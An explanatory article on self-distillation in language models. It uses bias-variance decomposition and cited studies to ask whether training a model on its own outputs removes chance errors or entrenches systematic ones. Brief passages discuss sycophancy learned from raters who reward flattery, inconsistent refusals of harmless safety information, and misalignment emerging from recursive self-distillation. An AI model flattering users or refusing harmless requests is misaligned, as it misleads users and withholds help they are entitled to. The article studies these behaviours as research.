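# Does distilling a model into itself remove its idiosyncratic errors or reinforce its misconceptions?

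## What it means to distil a model into itself

Self-distillation means training a machine-learning model on outputs that the same model, or an earlier copy of it, produced. It grew out of knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger and better one (the teacher). The benefit to the student is easy to see when the teacher is better, but less obvious when the two are the same model. Self-distillation has still spread quickly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) puts the number of works in a single branch of it at more than two hundred.

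Every model makes errors, and self-distillation puts those errors into the training data. Which does it remove, and which does it reinforce? Does that depend on whether the model makes an error by chance or every time?

Distilling a model into itself might remove its mistakes if they are random. The average of twenty readings from a noisy thermometer is usually more accurate than a single reading because the random errors cancel, and a student that learns from many outputs at once should likewise end up with fewer random mistakes. But distillation might also reinforce the model's misconceptions, just as someone who revises from notes with the wrong date for a battle won't discover the right date and will remember the wrong one more firmly.

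### Models, labels and distances

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Qwen3, a family of open models that appears in many of the experiments, has about 150,000 possible tokens. To write an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. The notation $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ means the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.

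Training adjusts a model's weights to make some target text more probable. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the training examples, and its gradient determines which way to move each weight. A target can be a hard label, which names one answer ("cat"), or a soft label, which gives a whole distribution ("cat 80%, fox 15%, dog 5%"). Text written by a teacher acts as a string of hard labels, and the teacher's full next-token probabilities act as soft ones. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so both kinds of label lead to the same objective, although sampled text is noisier.

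How far apart two distributions $q$ and $p$ are is something researchers mostly measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises a student for missing anything the teacher might produce, while reverse KL puts the student first and lets it settle on one of the teacher's likely answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard identity that cross-entropy equals the forward KL from the data to the model, plus a constant that training cannot change. So training a student on a teacher's samples with the usual cross-entropy loss only pushes it to match the teacher's distribution, whether or not the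 teacher is right.

### Four procedures under one name

"Self-distillation" refers to at least four methods, which differ in what the model copies and where each round starts. A round consists of producing outputs from a model and training the next model on them. Every round can start from the original weights (a *fresh start*) or from the weights the previous round produced (*continual training*).

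The older procedure is refitting a model on its own labels. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe it for classifiers and regression models. A teacher learns from labelled data and then predicts a label for each of the same inputs. A student with the same architecture learns from a blend of the two sets of labels, with the loss

$$\xi\,\ell(y_T, y_S) + (1-\xi)\,\ell(y, y_S)$$

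where $y$ is the original label, $y_T$ the teacher's prediction, $y_S$ the student's, and $\xi$ the "imitation parameter". At $\xi = 1$ the student learns from the teacher's labels alone. At $\xi = 0$ it simply becomes the teacher again. This is a fresh start, since the student inherits labels but no weights; the "born-again networks" of 2018 are a well-known example.

The simplest way to distil a language model into itself is to fine-tune it on text that it has sampled. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the same model on the rest without checking whether the programs worked. They did this for one round, starting from the model's existing weights. When the procedure is repeated, each round can train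 either the initial model or the latest one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, fine-tune the initial model each time on text from the latest one, so only the text passes from one round to the next. Huang and colleagues analyse the continual version, in which every step samples from the current weights and then updates them.

Context-conditioned self-distillation is the newest of the four and the least like copying. The teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution, an error message or an instruction. The student learns to match the teacher without that text. In the version that Robert and Qader walk through, the student first writes an answer to a problem. The model then runs over that same answer a second time with the reference solution in the prompt, and generates nothing; it only supplies its next-token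 probabilities at each position. The loss measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and training shrinks the gap by moving the student. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, write the loss, for extra text $f$, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta; x, f) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)]} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

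Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the expression inside it as fixed. Without it, training could close the gap the wrong way, by teaching the model to ignore $f$.

This loss is *on-policy*, meaning that the student trains on text it wrote itself. In the *off-policy* form, the teacher writes the text with $f$ in its prompt, and the two distributions inside the KL swap places. The student trains continually in both forms, but methods differ in how they treat the teacher. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' set-up, each updated student becomes the next teacher. Other methods freeze the teacher at the initial weights or use a moving average of the student's weights. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much the extra text helps with reasoning is in dispute.

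The last method is preference training on a model's own outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues used it to simulate users who always prefer the newest model, taking the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Their main version is continual, but they also ran a variant that restarted from the initial weights every round.

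### Perfect copying changes nothing

In the simplest version of the second procedure, the teacher samples answers at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. The student starts with the teacher's weights and trains on all of these answers, without any filtering.

Nothing does. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and averaging under $p$ cancels the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

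The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of self-training a fixed point. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) reach the same result in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, where a model trains on its own answers weighted by a reward. If every answer earns a reward of +1, the reward doesn't distinguish between answers and the expected update is zero.

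Suppose a model trained on its own samples answers some question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a single adjustable score for A sets these probabilities. Each A in the training data pushes the score up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each B pushes it down by 0.6. In a hundred samples, sixty pushes of 0.4 add up to 24, and so do forty pushes of 0.6. The upward and downward pushes cancel because B appears less often but moves the score further each time.

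Perfect copying leaves the error rate unchanged whichever answer is correct. If A is right, the model is wrong 40% of the time both before and after training. If B is right, it is wrong 60% of the time both before and after. Copying therefore neither removes the error nor reinforces it, and both intuitions fail here. Averaging twenty thermometer readings reduces the scatter, but a student that fits a distribution learns to reproduce the scatter. The revision analogy fails because the notes sometimes contain the other date.

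Much the same result holds if the student starts from fresh weights instead of the teacher's. Its first gradients are not zero, because it does not match the teacher yet. But the loss is still lowest where the two distributions coincide, so a student with unlimited samples and enough capacity also ends at 60/40. Soft labels give the same result without sampling, because the gradient on each token's score is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is zero once they agree.

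### Five departures from it

If copying does nothing, any effect self-distillation has on a model's errors must come from another part of the procedure. There are five main candidates, and real methods usually combine several.

With finite samples, the change is zero only on average. Ten draws from the 60/40 model contain exactly six As about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the student fits a different split, such as 70/30 or 50/50, and the next round starts from there. Huang and colleagues show that in continual training the weights then form a martingale, a random walk whose expected next position is its current one. Neither answer gains in expectation, but variety tends to shrink. If the student fits its ten samples exactly, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls by a tenth each round, and a round containing only As eliminates B permanently. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version,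 in which expected entropy (a measure of how spread out the answers are) falls as long as entropy is a concave function of the weights along every possible update.

The effect seems to show up in practice. Lu sampled from Qwen3-32B at temperature 1, trained it on the samples, and found that it got worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. Lu suggests that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update shifts the model slightly, and the samples then no longer quite match its distribution. *Break Step* (2026) describes self-training loops in which seven models quickly lost variety when every generation replayed the same random draws, but kept it when the draws were independent. This kind of loss can be one route to model collapse if it continues long enough.

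A student cannot match its teacher exactly if it is regularised with a penalty on large weights, is too small, or stops training early. What it fails to copy need not be random. Das and Sanghavi find support for both opening intuitions in linear regression with noisy labels. As the student imitates the teacher more closely, label noise affects it less, but its bias (systematic error) grows.

A sampling program can alter the model's probabilities. At temperature $T$ it raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so the 60/40 model becomes roughly 69/31 at $T = 0.5$ and 55/45 at $T = 2$. Truncation discards unlikely tokens, and in the extreme case keeps only A. Voting has a similar effect. If the program draws three answers and keeps the majority, A wins 65% of the time. Except in the $T = 2$ case, a student that copies these outputs moves towards the answer that was already most likely.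 This is usually called sharpening, and it favours A whether or not A is true.

Zhang and colleagues' method depends on this departure. They combined a raised temperature with truncation, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Good examples in the training data cannot explain much of the gain, because in a stress test at temperature 2 with no truncation, about 62% of the samples contained no code and the score still reached 48.1%.

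Sometimes the alteration is accidental, because training systems often sample from a lower-precision copy of the model or from one that is a few updates old. Marek and Ryabinin show that the expected gradient is then no longer zero and pulls the model towards the distorted copy. The system then refreshes the copy from the new weights and distorts it again in the same way, so the error compounds.

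Context-conditioned methods deliberately make the teacher differ from the student by adding text to the teacher's prompt. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that if the reference solution is removed from that prompt and the model stays in the same mode, the teacher is identical to the initial student, which then has nothing to learn from it. The added text therefore supplies the training signal, whether it helps or harms. A correct solution brings in information that the model may not have had, but uninformative text can also have an effect. One of the cues that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried was "I like Owls".

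Selection changes the distribution the student copies by keeping some outputs and dropping others. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a filter discards half of the Bs, the student trains on data that are 75% A. Marek and Ryabinin's analysis shows that when a model trains on its own samples, the expected update equals the covariance between an answer's reward and the update that answer would produce alone, so the model changes on average only if answers receive different rewards. Preference training is selection of this kind, and in Roe and colleagues' version the criterion is which model wrote the answer. The effect of selection depends on where the criterion comes from. When B is correct but the model usually answers A, program tests can select B, whereas a filter based on the model's own confidence will keep A.

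## Idiosyncratic errors and misconceptions told apart

A model may answer A when the correct answer is B for several reasons. The sampling program may have drawn an unlikely answer that a second draw would correct. The model may have learned A in this training run but would have learned B in another run on the same data. Or nearly every model trained on similar data may answer A. These errors look the same when the answer is graded, but self-distillation affects them differently.

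### What one averages over

Random error is the part that averaging removes, so whether an error counts as random depends on what one averages over. One can average over repeated answers from the same model, or over models trained with the same data and code but different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. One can also average over models from different makers, which differ in data, architecture and training methods.

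An error is idiosyncratic to a sample if it disappears in another sample, and to a training run if it disappears in another run. A misconception persists across samples and runs because the data, the training signal or the architecture makes it likely. Another company's model may still not have it if that company's data lacks whatever caused it.

Textbooks usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times and averaging over the resulting models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead holds one model fixed and averages over its samples. A mistake that the model from one training run always makes, and models from other runs never make, therefore counts as variance under the textbook method but as bias in that paper.

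It helps to keep the levels apart in the formula. Let $t$ be the true answer to a numerical question, $Y$ a sampled answer, $m_r$ the mean answer of training run $r$, and $\bar m$ the mean over all runs. The error of one answer is then a sum of three parts:

$$Y - t = (\bar m - t) + (m_r - \bar m) + (Y - m_r)$$

Squaring this gives three squares and some cross-terms. The cross-terms average to zero, because answers scatter evenly around their run's mean and the runs scatter evenly around the overall mean. That leaves

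$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-t)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar m - t)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_r(m_r)}_{\text{between runs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid r)\big]}_{\text{within a run}}$$

Suppose the true answer is 10 and five runs have mean answers of 12, 9, 13, 10 and 11. Within each run, answers vary around the mean with variance 3. The overall mean is 11, so the squared bias is 1. The runs deviate from 11 by 1, −2, 2, −1 and 0, so the between-run variance is 2. The expected squared error is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

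| Mean answer of the run | Expected squared error of one answer | Squared error after averaging many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over runs | 6 | 3 |

Averaging one model's own samples can remove only the error of 3, which varies between samples. The run with a mean of 12 still answers 12, but more consistently. Pooling all five runs removes another 2 and gives 11. Removing the remaining error of 1 requires information from outside these runs, such as the truth itself or another maker's models, if those models err in the opposite direction.

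The 3 is also the most a self-distilled student can gain from averaging, and it can gain that much only if its teacher's answers are first combined, for example by averaging or voting.

The same split into bias and variance works for multiple-choice questions, with probabilities in place of numbers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

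The share of error that averaging can remove depends heavily on the task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Each model answered each problem about 350 times. For the median model, 90.6% of the variance in error came from the model's mean error on each problem, which all its answers shared. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The models sampled at a low temperature, which limits the scatter, but raising the temperature changed the error of the averaged answers by about 1% at most. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, so averaging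 can remove a larger share of the error in long reasoning.

### The view from inside one run

The run that answers 12 on average is two units too high. One unit is a misconception it shares with the other runs, and the other is its own idiosyncratic error. Drawing more samples from this run only gives better estimates of its mean, 12, and its variance, 3, and neither the truth nor the other runs' mean can be calculated from those two numbers. We therefore can't distinguish an idiosyncratic error from a misconception using one run's samples, because the model gives the wrong answer just as often and just as confidently in both cases.

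Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. When a model got a question wrong, they sampled fifteen more answers at temperature 0.5 and classed the error as self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors did not become much rarer.

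The researchers then tried to detect the errors. One common detector measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, it scored 0.88 at distinguishing correct answers from inconsistent errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.46. A classifier that used the model's internal activations scored 0.79, so the activations contain some information about the error. But the researchers trained that classifier on answers they had already marked right or wrong. Adding the activations of a different model processing the same answer raised the score to 0.87.

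The second model helps because the two models rarely share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, so most of Qwen's consistent errors were not universal. But the comparison can't show whether those errors came from Qwen's data or from that one training run, because Llama differs in maker, data and size. Finding out would require training Qwen again.

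Self-distillation also makes the two kinds of error harder to separate afterwards. Suppose five new students with different seeds learn from the answers of the run that gives 12. If they fit those answers well, all five will give about 12, although training on the original data might have put them anywhere from 9 to 13. The extra unit of error began as an accident of one seed, but it now recurs across training runs because the new training data leads to it, which makes it a misconception by definition. Reinitializing the weights does not prevent this, because the labels contain the error.

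### How much runs of the same model differ

The between-run term is the hardest of the three to measure because each data point requires a full training run. The best evidence comes from very small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended a family of open models to ten runs on the same data at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Some of that disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small often perform close to chance.

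*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection, using five random seeds at each size. The models' predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply as the models began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, continued to depend most on the seed. If the same pattern holds for facts, errors peculiar to a single run should mostly concern rarely mentioned facts, and larger models should make fewer of them. Nobody has shown this for models of the size that companies now release.

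A rule of thumb for classifiers implies that roughly half of a model's errors would recur under a new seed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, relies on an earlier finding that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them errs. Let $e$ be the error rate and $b$ the share of cases that both models get wrong. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in $2(e-b)$ of cases. Setting this equal to $e$ gives $b = e/2$.

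Most self-distillation of language models does not retrain from scratch, so the relevant seed is the one used in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that individual predictions vary significantly when only this seed changes, and that a stable overall score can hide this variation.

### How much different makers' models share

Comparisons between models from different makers are easier to run and much more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Agreement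 was higher between models that shared a company or architecture, and between more accurate models even when they shared neither.

This figure and the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, with a short list of wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and included the many that the larger model got right.

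Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy more directly. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected probability. They too found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. When they trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, the strong model gained more when the two were less similar. That is discouraging for self-distillation, where teacher and student are as similar as two models can be.

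Newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so all the models seem to fail together on a few problems, though with 17 cases the exact excess is uncertain. Having the same maker made little difference. In one mix of benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families, and on a harder benchmark it was 0.40 and 0.38.

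On the Fermi problems, the errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, drifting towards about a million. This tendency is a misconception in the full sense, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the error common to a model's answers to the same problem. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model with itself, while thirty samples from one model reduced it by only 1.7%. However, no mixture did better than the most accurate model alone.

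Models seem to share errors in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Shared errors explain only part of that shortfall, because the vote also included weak models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation arises because an outcome that nobody expected gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

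In all of these studies, models can fail together because they learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, or because the question is misleading or the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a benchmark of about 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same option, which is reason to suspect the key. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own answer key and flagged 5.5% of the problems as possible label errors. Removing those problems barely changed the pattern, so most of the shared error in their data comes from the models or the problems.

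### Errors in values

For values, we have no answer key to supply the true answer $t$, so we can't compute the formula's squared-bias term, though we can still measure both variances. Hägele and colleagues had this problem with open-ended safety questions, where they could measure how much a model's answers varied but not how far off they were on average. To call a value mistaken, we need a substitute for the truth, such as the developers' specification, what the people affected would endorse on reflection, or consistency with the model's other judgements. The choice of standard can change the verdict even in simple cases.

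Suppose one training run produces a model that works lighthouses into its answers, and no other run does. A specification is unlikely to mention lighthouses, but any requirement to stay on topic would cover them. Users might enjoy the first mention but would soon want the habit gone. A consistency check would not flag the habit, because the model mentions lighthouses everywhere and may well give answers that endorse doing so when asked. Averaging the model's own answers would not remove the habit, though retraining would.

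A misconception can easily be mistaken for an accident of one seed. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Another run with the same reward would probably have picked up the habit too, which makes it closer to a misconception than to an idiosyncratic error.

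Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a clearer example of an error that training favours. If human raters reward flattery, a model that fits their ratings well will flatter, whatever its seed. This is an error if the specification is a written rule against flattery, but not if the specification is the reward itself. Hägele and colleagues make the same distinction when they split bias into the model's distance from its training objective and the objective's distance from what its designers intended. Sycophancy of this kind lies entirely in the second part. The appeal to reflection matters here as well, because raters approved of the flattery when they saw it but might withdraw their approval if they saw its effects over a hundred conversations. Checking for consistency catches some sycophancy, such as when a model tells one user that a business plan is brilliant and another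 that the same plan is hopeless, but it doesn't catch a model that praises every plan.

Training data can also tilt a model's values without any rater making a mistake. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. On questions the training data covered, all three models gave more lopsided answers than the data. The effect remained when the researchers compared full probabilities instead of top answers, but shrank when the models reasoned before answering. Because it appeared in all three models, a random seed is unlikely to explain it. The effect is an error only if one thinks the model should match the mixture or favour neither group, and the data cannot show whether it should do either.

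Consistency helps most with refusals that change with wording. If a model explains which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but refuses when the user asks which ones produce toxic gas, at least one of the two responses is wrong, though checking for consistency won't show which. A specification might, if it covers household chemicals, and so might the people affected, though a parent and a poison-control worker could disagree. If the model reliably responds the same way to a given wording, drawing more samples won't help, so one has to average over wordings. But if the model refuses seven wordings out of ten, a student that learns the majority response will refuse all ten. If the information was harmless, the student will be consistent but wrong more often than the original model.

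What a model says can also conflict with what it does. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes models that speak positively of African Americans when asked directly. Several of these models were more likely to assign a speaker a low-status job or convict them of a crime when the same content was in African American English instead of standard English. This kind of bias comes from human writing and appears in models from many developers, so neither a new seed nor a second model is likely to expose it. A consistency test can expose it if someone thinks to vary the dialect, but the model could meet the standard of consistency by changing either its decisions or what it says.

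## What repeated refitting does to noise and to systematic error

A student that copies its teacher perfectly inherits all of its errors. In the older kind of self-distillation, most students copy imperfectly because training penalizes complicated solutions. For regression, we can calculate exactly what they lose. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) does this for a procedure in which the first model trains on the real labels and each later model is fitted from scratch to the previous model's predictions on the same inputs.

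Their models use kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input from the labels of similar training examples. Any set of labels is a sum of patterns, some smooth and some jagged. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $d$, which measures how easily the method fits it, and smooth patterns usually have the larger eigenvalues. Fitting a model multiplies each pattern by

$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. The next model fits these shrunken labels and shrinks them again.

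### Strong patterns outlast weak ones

The table compares a strong pattern ($d = 10$) with a weak one ($d = 0.1$), assuming $c$ stays at 1. It gives the share of each pattern in the original labels that the model still reproduces.

| Model | Strong pattern ($d = 10$) | Weak pattern ($d = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 91% | 9.1% |
| After round 1 | 83% | 0.83% |
| After round 2 | 75% | 0.075% |
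| After round 3 | 68% | 0.0068% |

If the strong pattern is the truth and the weak one is noise, the first round helps, because it removes ten-elevenths of the remaining noise and only one-eleventh of the remaining truth. By the third round there is almost no noise left to remove, but the truth still shrinks by one-eleventh. Further rounds therefore make the model underfit, missing real structure in the data.

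With a constant $c$, the fit would shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, but in the procedure that Mobahi and colleagues analysed, it does reach zero. Each of their models is the simplest function whose average squared error on its labels is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. The labels shrink each round while the tolerance stays the same, so eventually the zero function fits them within the tolerance. The zero function is the simplest of all, and the one this kind of learner would produce with no data, so that round and every later one produce it.

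The paper gives a minimum number of rounds before this collapse:

$$\underline{t} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y_0\rVert}{\sqrt{K\epsilon}} - 1\right)$$

Here $\lVert y_0\rVert$ is the size of the original labels, $K$ is the number of examples, and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If the labels are 21 times the size of the tolerance $\sqrt{K\epsilon}$ and $\kappa$ is 4, at least five rounds can run without collapse, though the model may still underfit. With a tolerance of zero, every model fits its labels perfectly, so nothing changes from round to round.

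In a small demonstration, the researchers fitted a curve to eleven noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first brought the curve closer to the wave, then flattened it, and the fit collapsed after the third round. They also ran more than ten rounds with image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Test accuracy rose at first and then declined. The theory covers only squared error, but they saw a similar pattern with cross-entropy.

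Repeated refitting is a more selective filter than a single fit with a heavier penalty. As $c$ grows in a single fit, the strong pattern's surviving share can become at most 100 times the weak pattern's, because that is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Three rounds of self-distillation at $c = 1$ make it 10,000 times as large. Mobahi and colleagues make the same point about early stopping, which cannot concentrate the model on a few patterns in this way. Early stopping here means accepting a larger training error, not stopping self-distillation after a few rounds, which is often a good idea.

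### Noise falls faster than the truth, for a while

When to stop refitting depends on how noisy the original labels were. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) calculated this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* for linear regression with more features than examples. The first model trains on noisy labels, and each later model trains on fresh inputs labeled by the previous model without added noise.

Since there are fewer examples than features, the examples don't determine all of the student's weights. The student recovers the part of the teacher's weights that its own examples cover and sets the rest to zero. The next student's examples cover different directions, so it loses a different part. With at least as many examples as features, the student would recover its teacher exactly and the rounds would have no effect.

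In the simplest case, the inputs have variance $s$ along one strong direction and variance 1 along all others. The true relationship lies along the strong direction and has squared size $r^2$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise and $\tau$ the number of features per example, minus one. Each fit keeps only a fraction $g = s/(s+\tau)$ of the truth. The expected squared error after round $t$ is a sum of systematic and stochastic error, $R_t = B_t + V_t$, where

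$$B_t = s\,r^2\,(1-g^{\,t+1})^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,g^{\,2t+2}$$

and the stochastic error starts at $V_0 = \sigma^2/\tau + \tau r^2 g^2/s$. The systematic error grows because the surviving share of the truth, $g^{\,t+1}$, falls with every fit. Each round divides the old stochastic error by $1+\tau$, but adds a little more, because which directions a student's examples cover is a matter of chance.

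Take $r^2 = 1$, $s = 25$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\tau = 1$, which means twice as many features as examples.

| Round | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first model) | 0.037 | 4.037 | 4.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 2.053 | 2.195 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 1.058 | 1.366 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.558 | 1.085 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.306 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 1.099 | 0.178 | 1.277 |

Three rounds cut the error by almost three quarters. After that, further rounds remove more true signal than noise, and if refitting continued forever, the error would rise to 25, the error of always predicting zero. There is a best stopping point only because the signal shrinks more slowly than the noise. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, both would shrink at the same rate, and either every round would help or every round would hurt.

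Wu and colleagues also give a way to find the stopping point without a separate test set. They estimate the error after each round by comparing the current model with the noisy labels the first model was trained on, and correct for the first model having already fitted those labels. So their method requires the original data, even though the later students never train on it.

One experiment tested whether neural networks behave similarly, starting with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of the labels corrupted. Each later network started from scratch and learned from new photographs labelled by the previous one. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0% by the fourth. With 80% of the labels corrupted, it fell throughout. These results fit the theory, although the later rise is small. Because the labels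 were corrupted at random, the experiment measures how self-distillation treats noise, not how it treats misconceptions.

### A strong falsehood survives as well as a strong truth

The theory has the same gap, because it assumes label errors are random. But we can deduce from the formulas how a systematic error would behave. Suppose the true coefficient along the strong direction is 1, and a consistent fault in the labels makes it look like 1.3. Nothing in the labels separates the false 0.3 from the true 1, so both shrink by the same factor, $s/(s+\tau) = 25/26$, in every round.

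At that rate, the false component takes about 18 rounds to halve, and its square, which is the fairer comparison with a variance, takes about nine. The variance of the inherited noise halves every round. By round 3, which has the lowest total in the table, self-distillation has removed 86% of the first model's stochastic error but only 11% of the false component.

Each round shrinks the whole coefficient, which starts at 1.3, towards zero, so even that 11% isn't really a correction. The coefficient passes the true value of 1 between the fifth and sixth rounds and keeps falling. If the fault in the labels had made it look like 0.7 instead, every round would have moved it further from the truth.

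A truth along one of the weak directions shrinks much faster, halving with every fit. If a falsehood along a strong direction and a truth along a weak one are equally large in the labels, the first model keeps 96% of the falsehood and 50% of the truth. After three more rounds, 85% of the falsehood is left but only 6% of the truth. Both have shrunk, but the falsehood has gone from about twice as large as the truth to about fourteen times as large.

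The filter therefore keeps any strong component of the labels, whether or not it is true. Stopping at the right time doesn't solve this, because the stopping rule relies on the same labels and would count the false component as signal.

### Mixing the original labels back in

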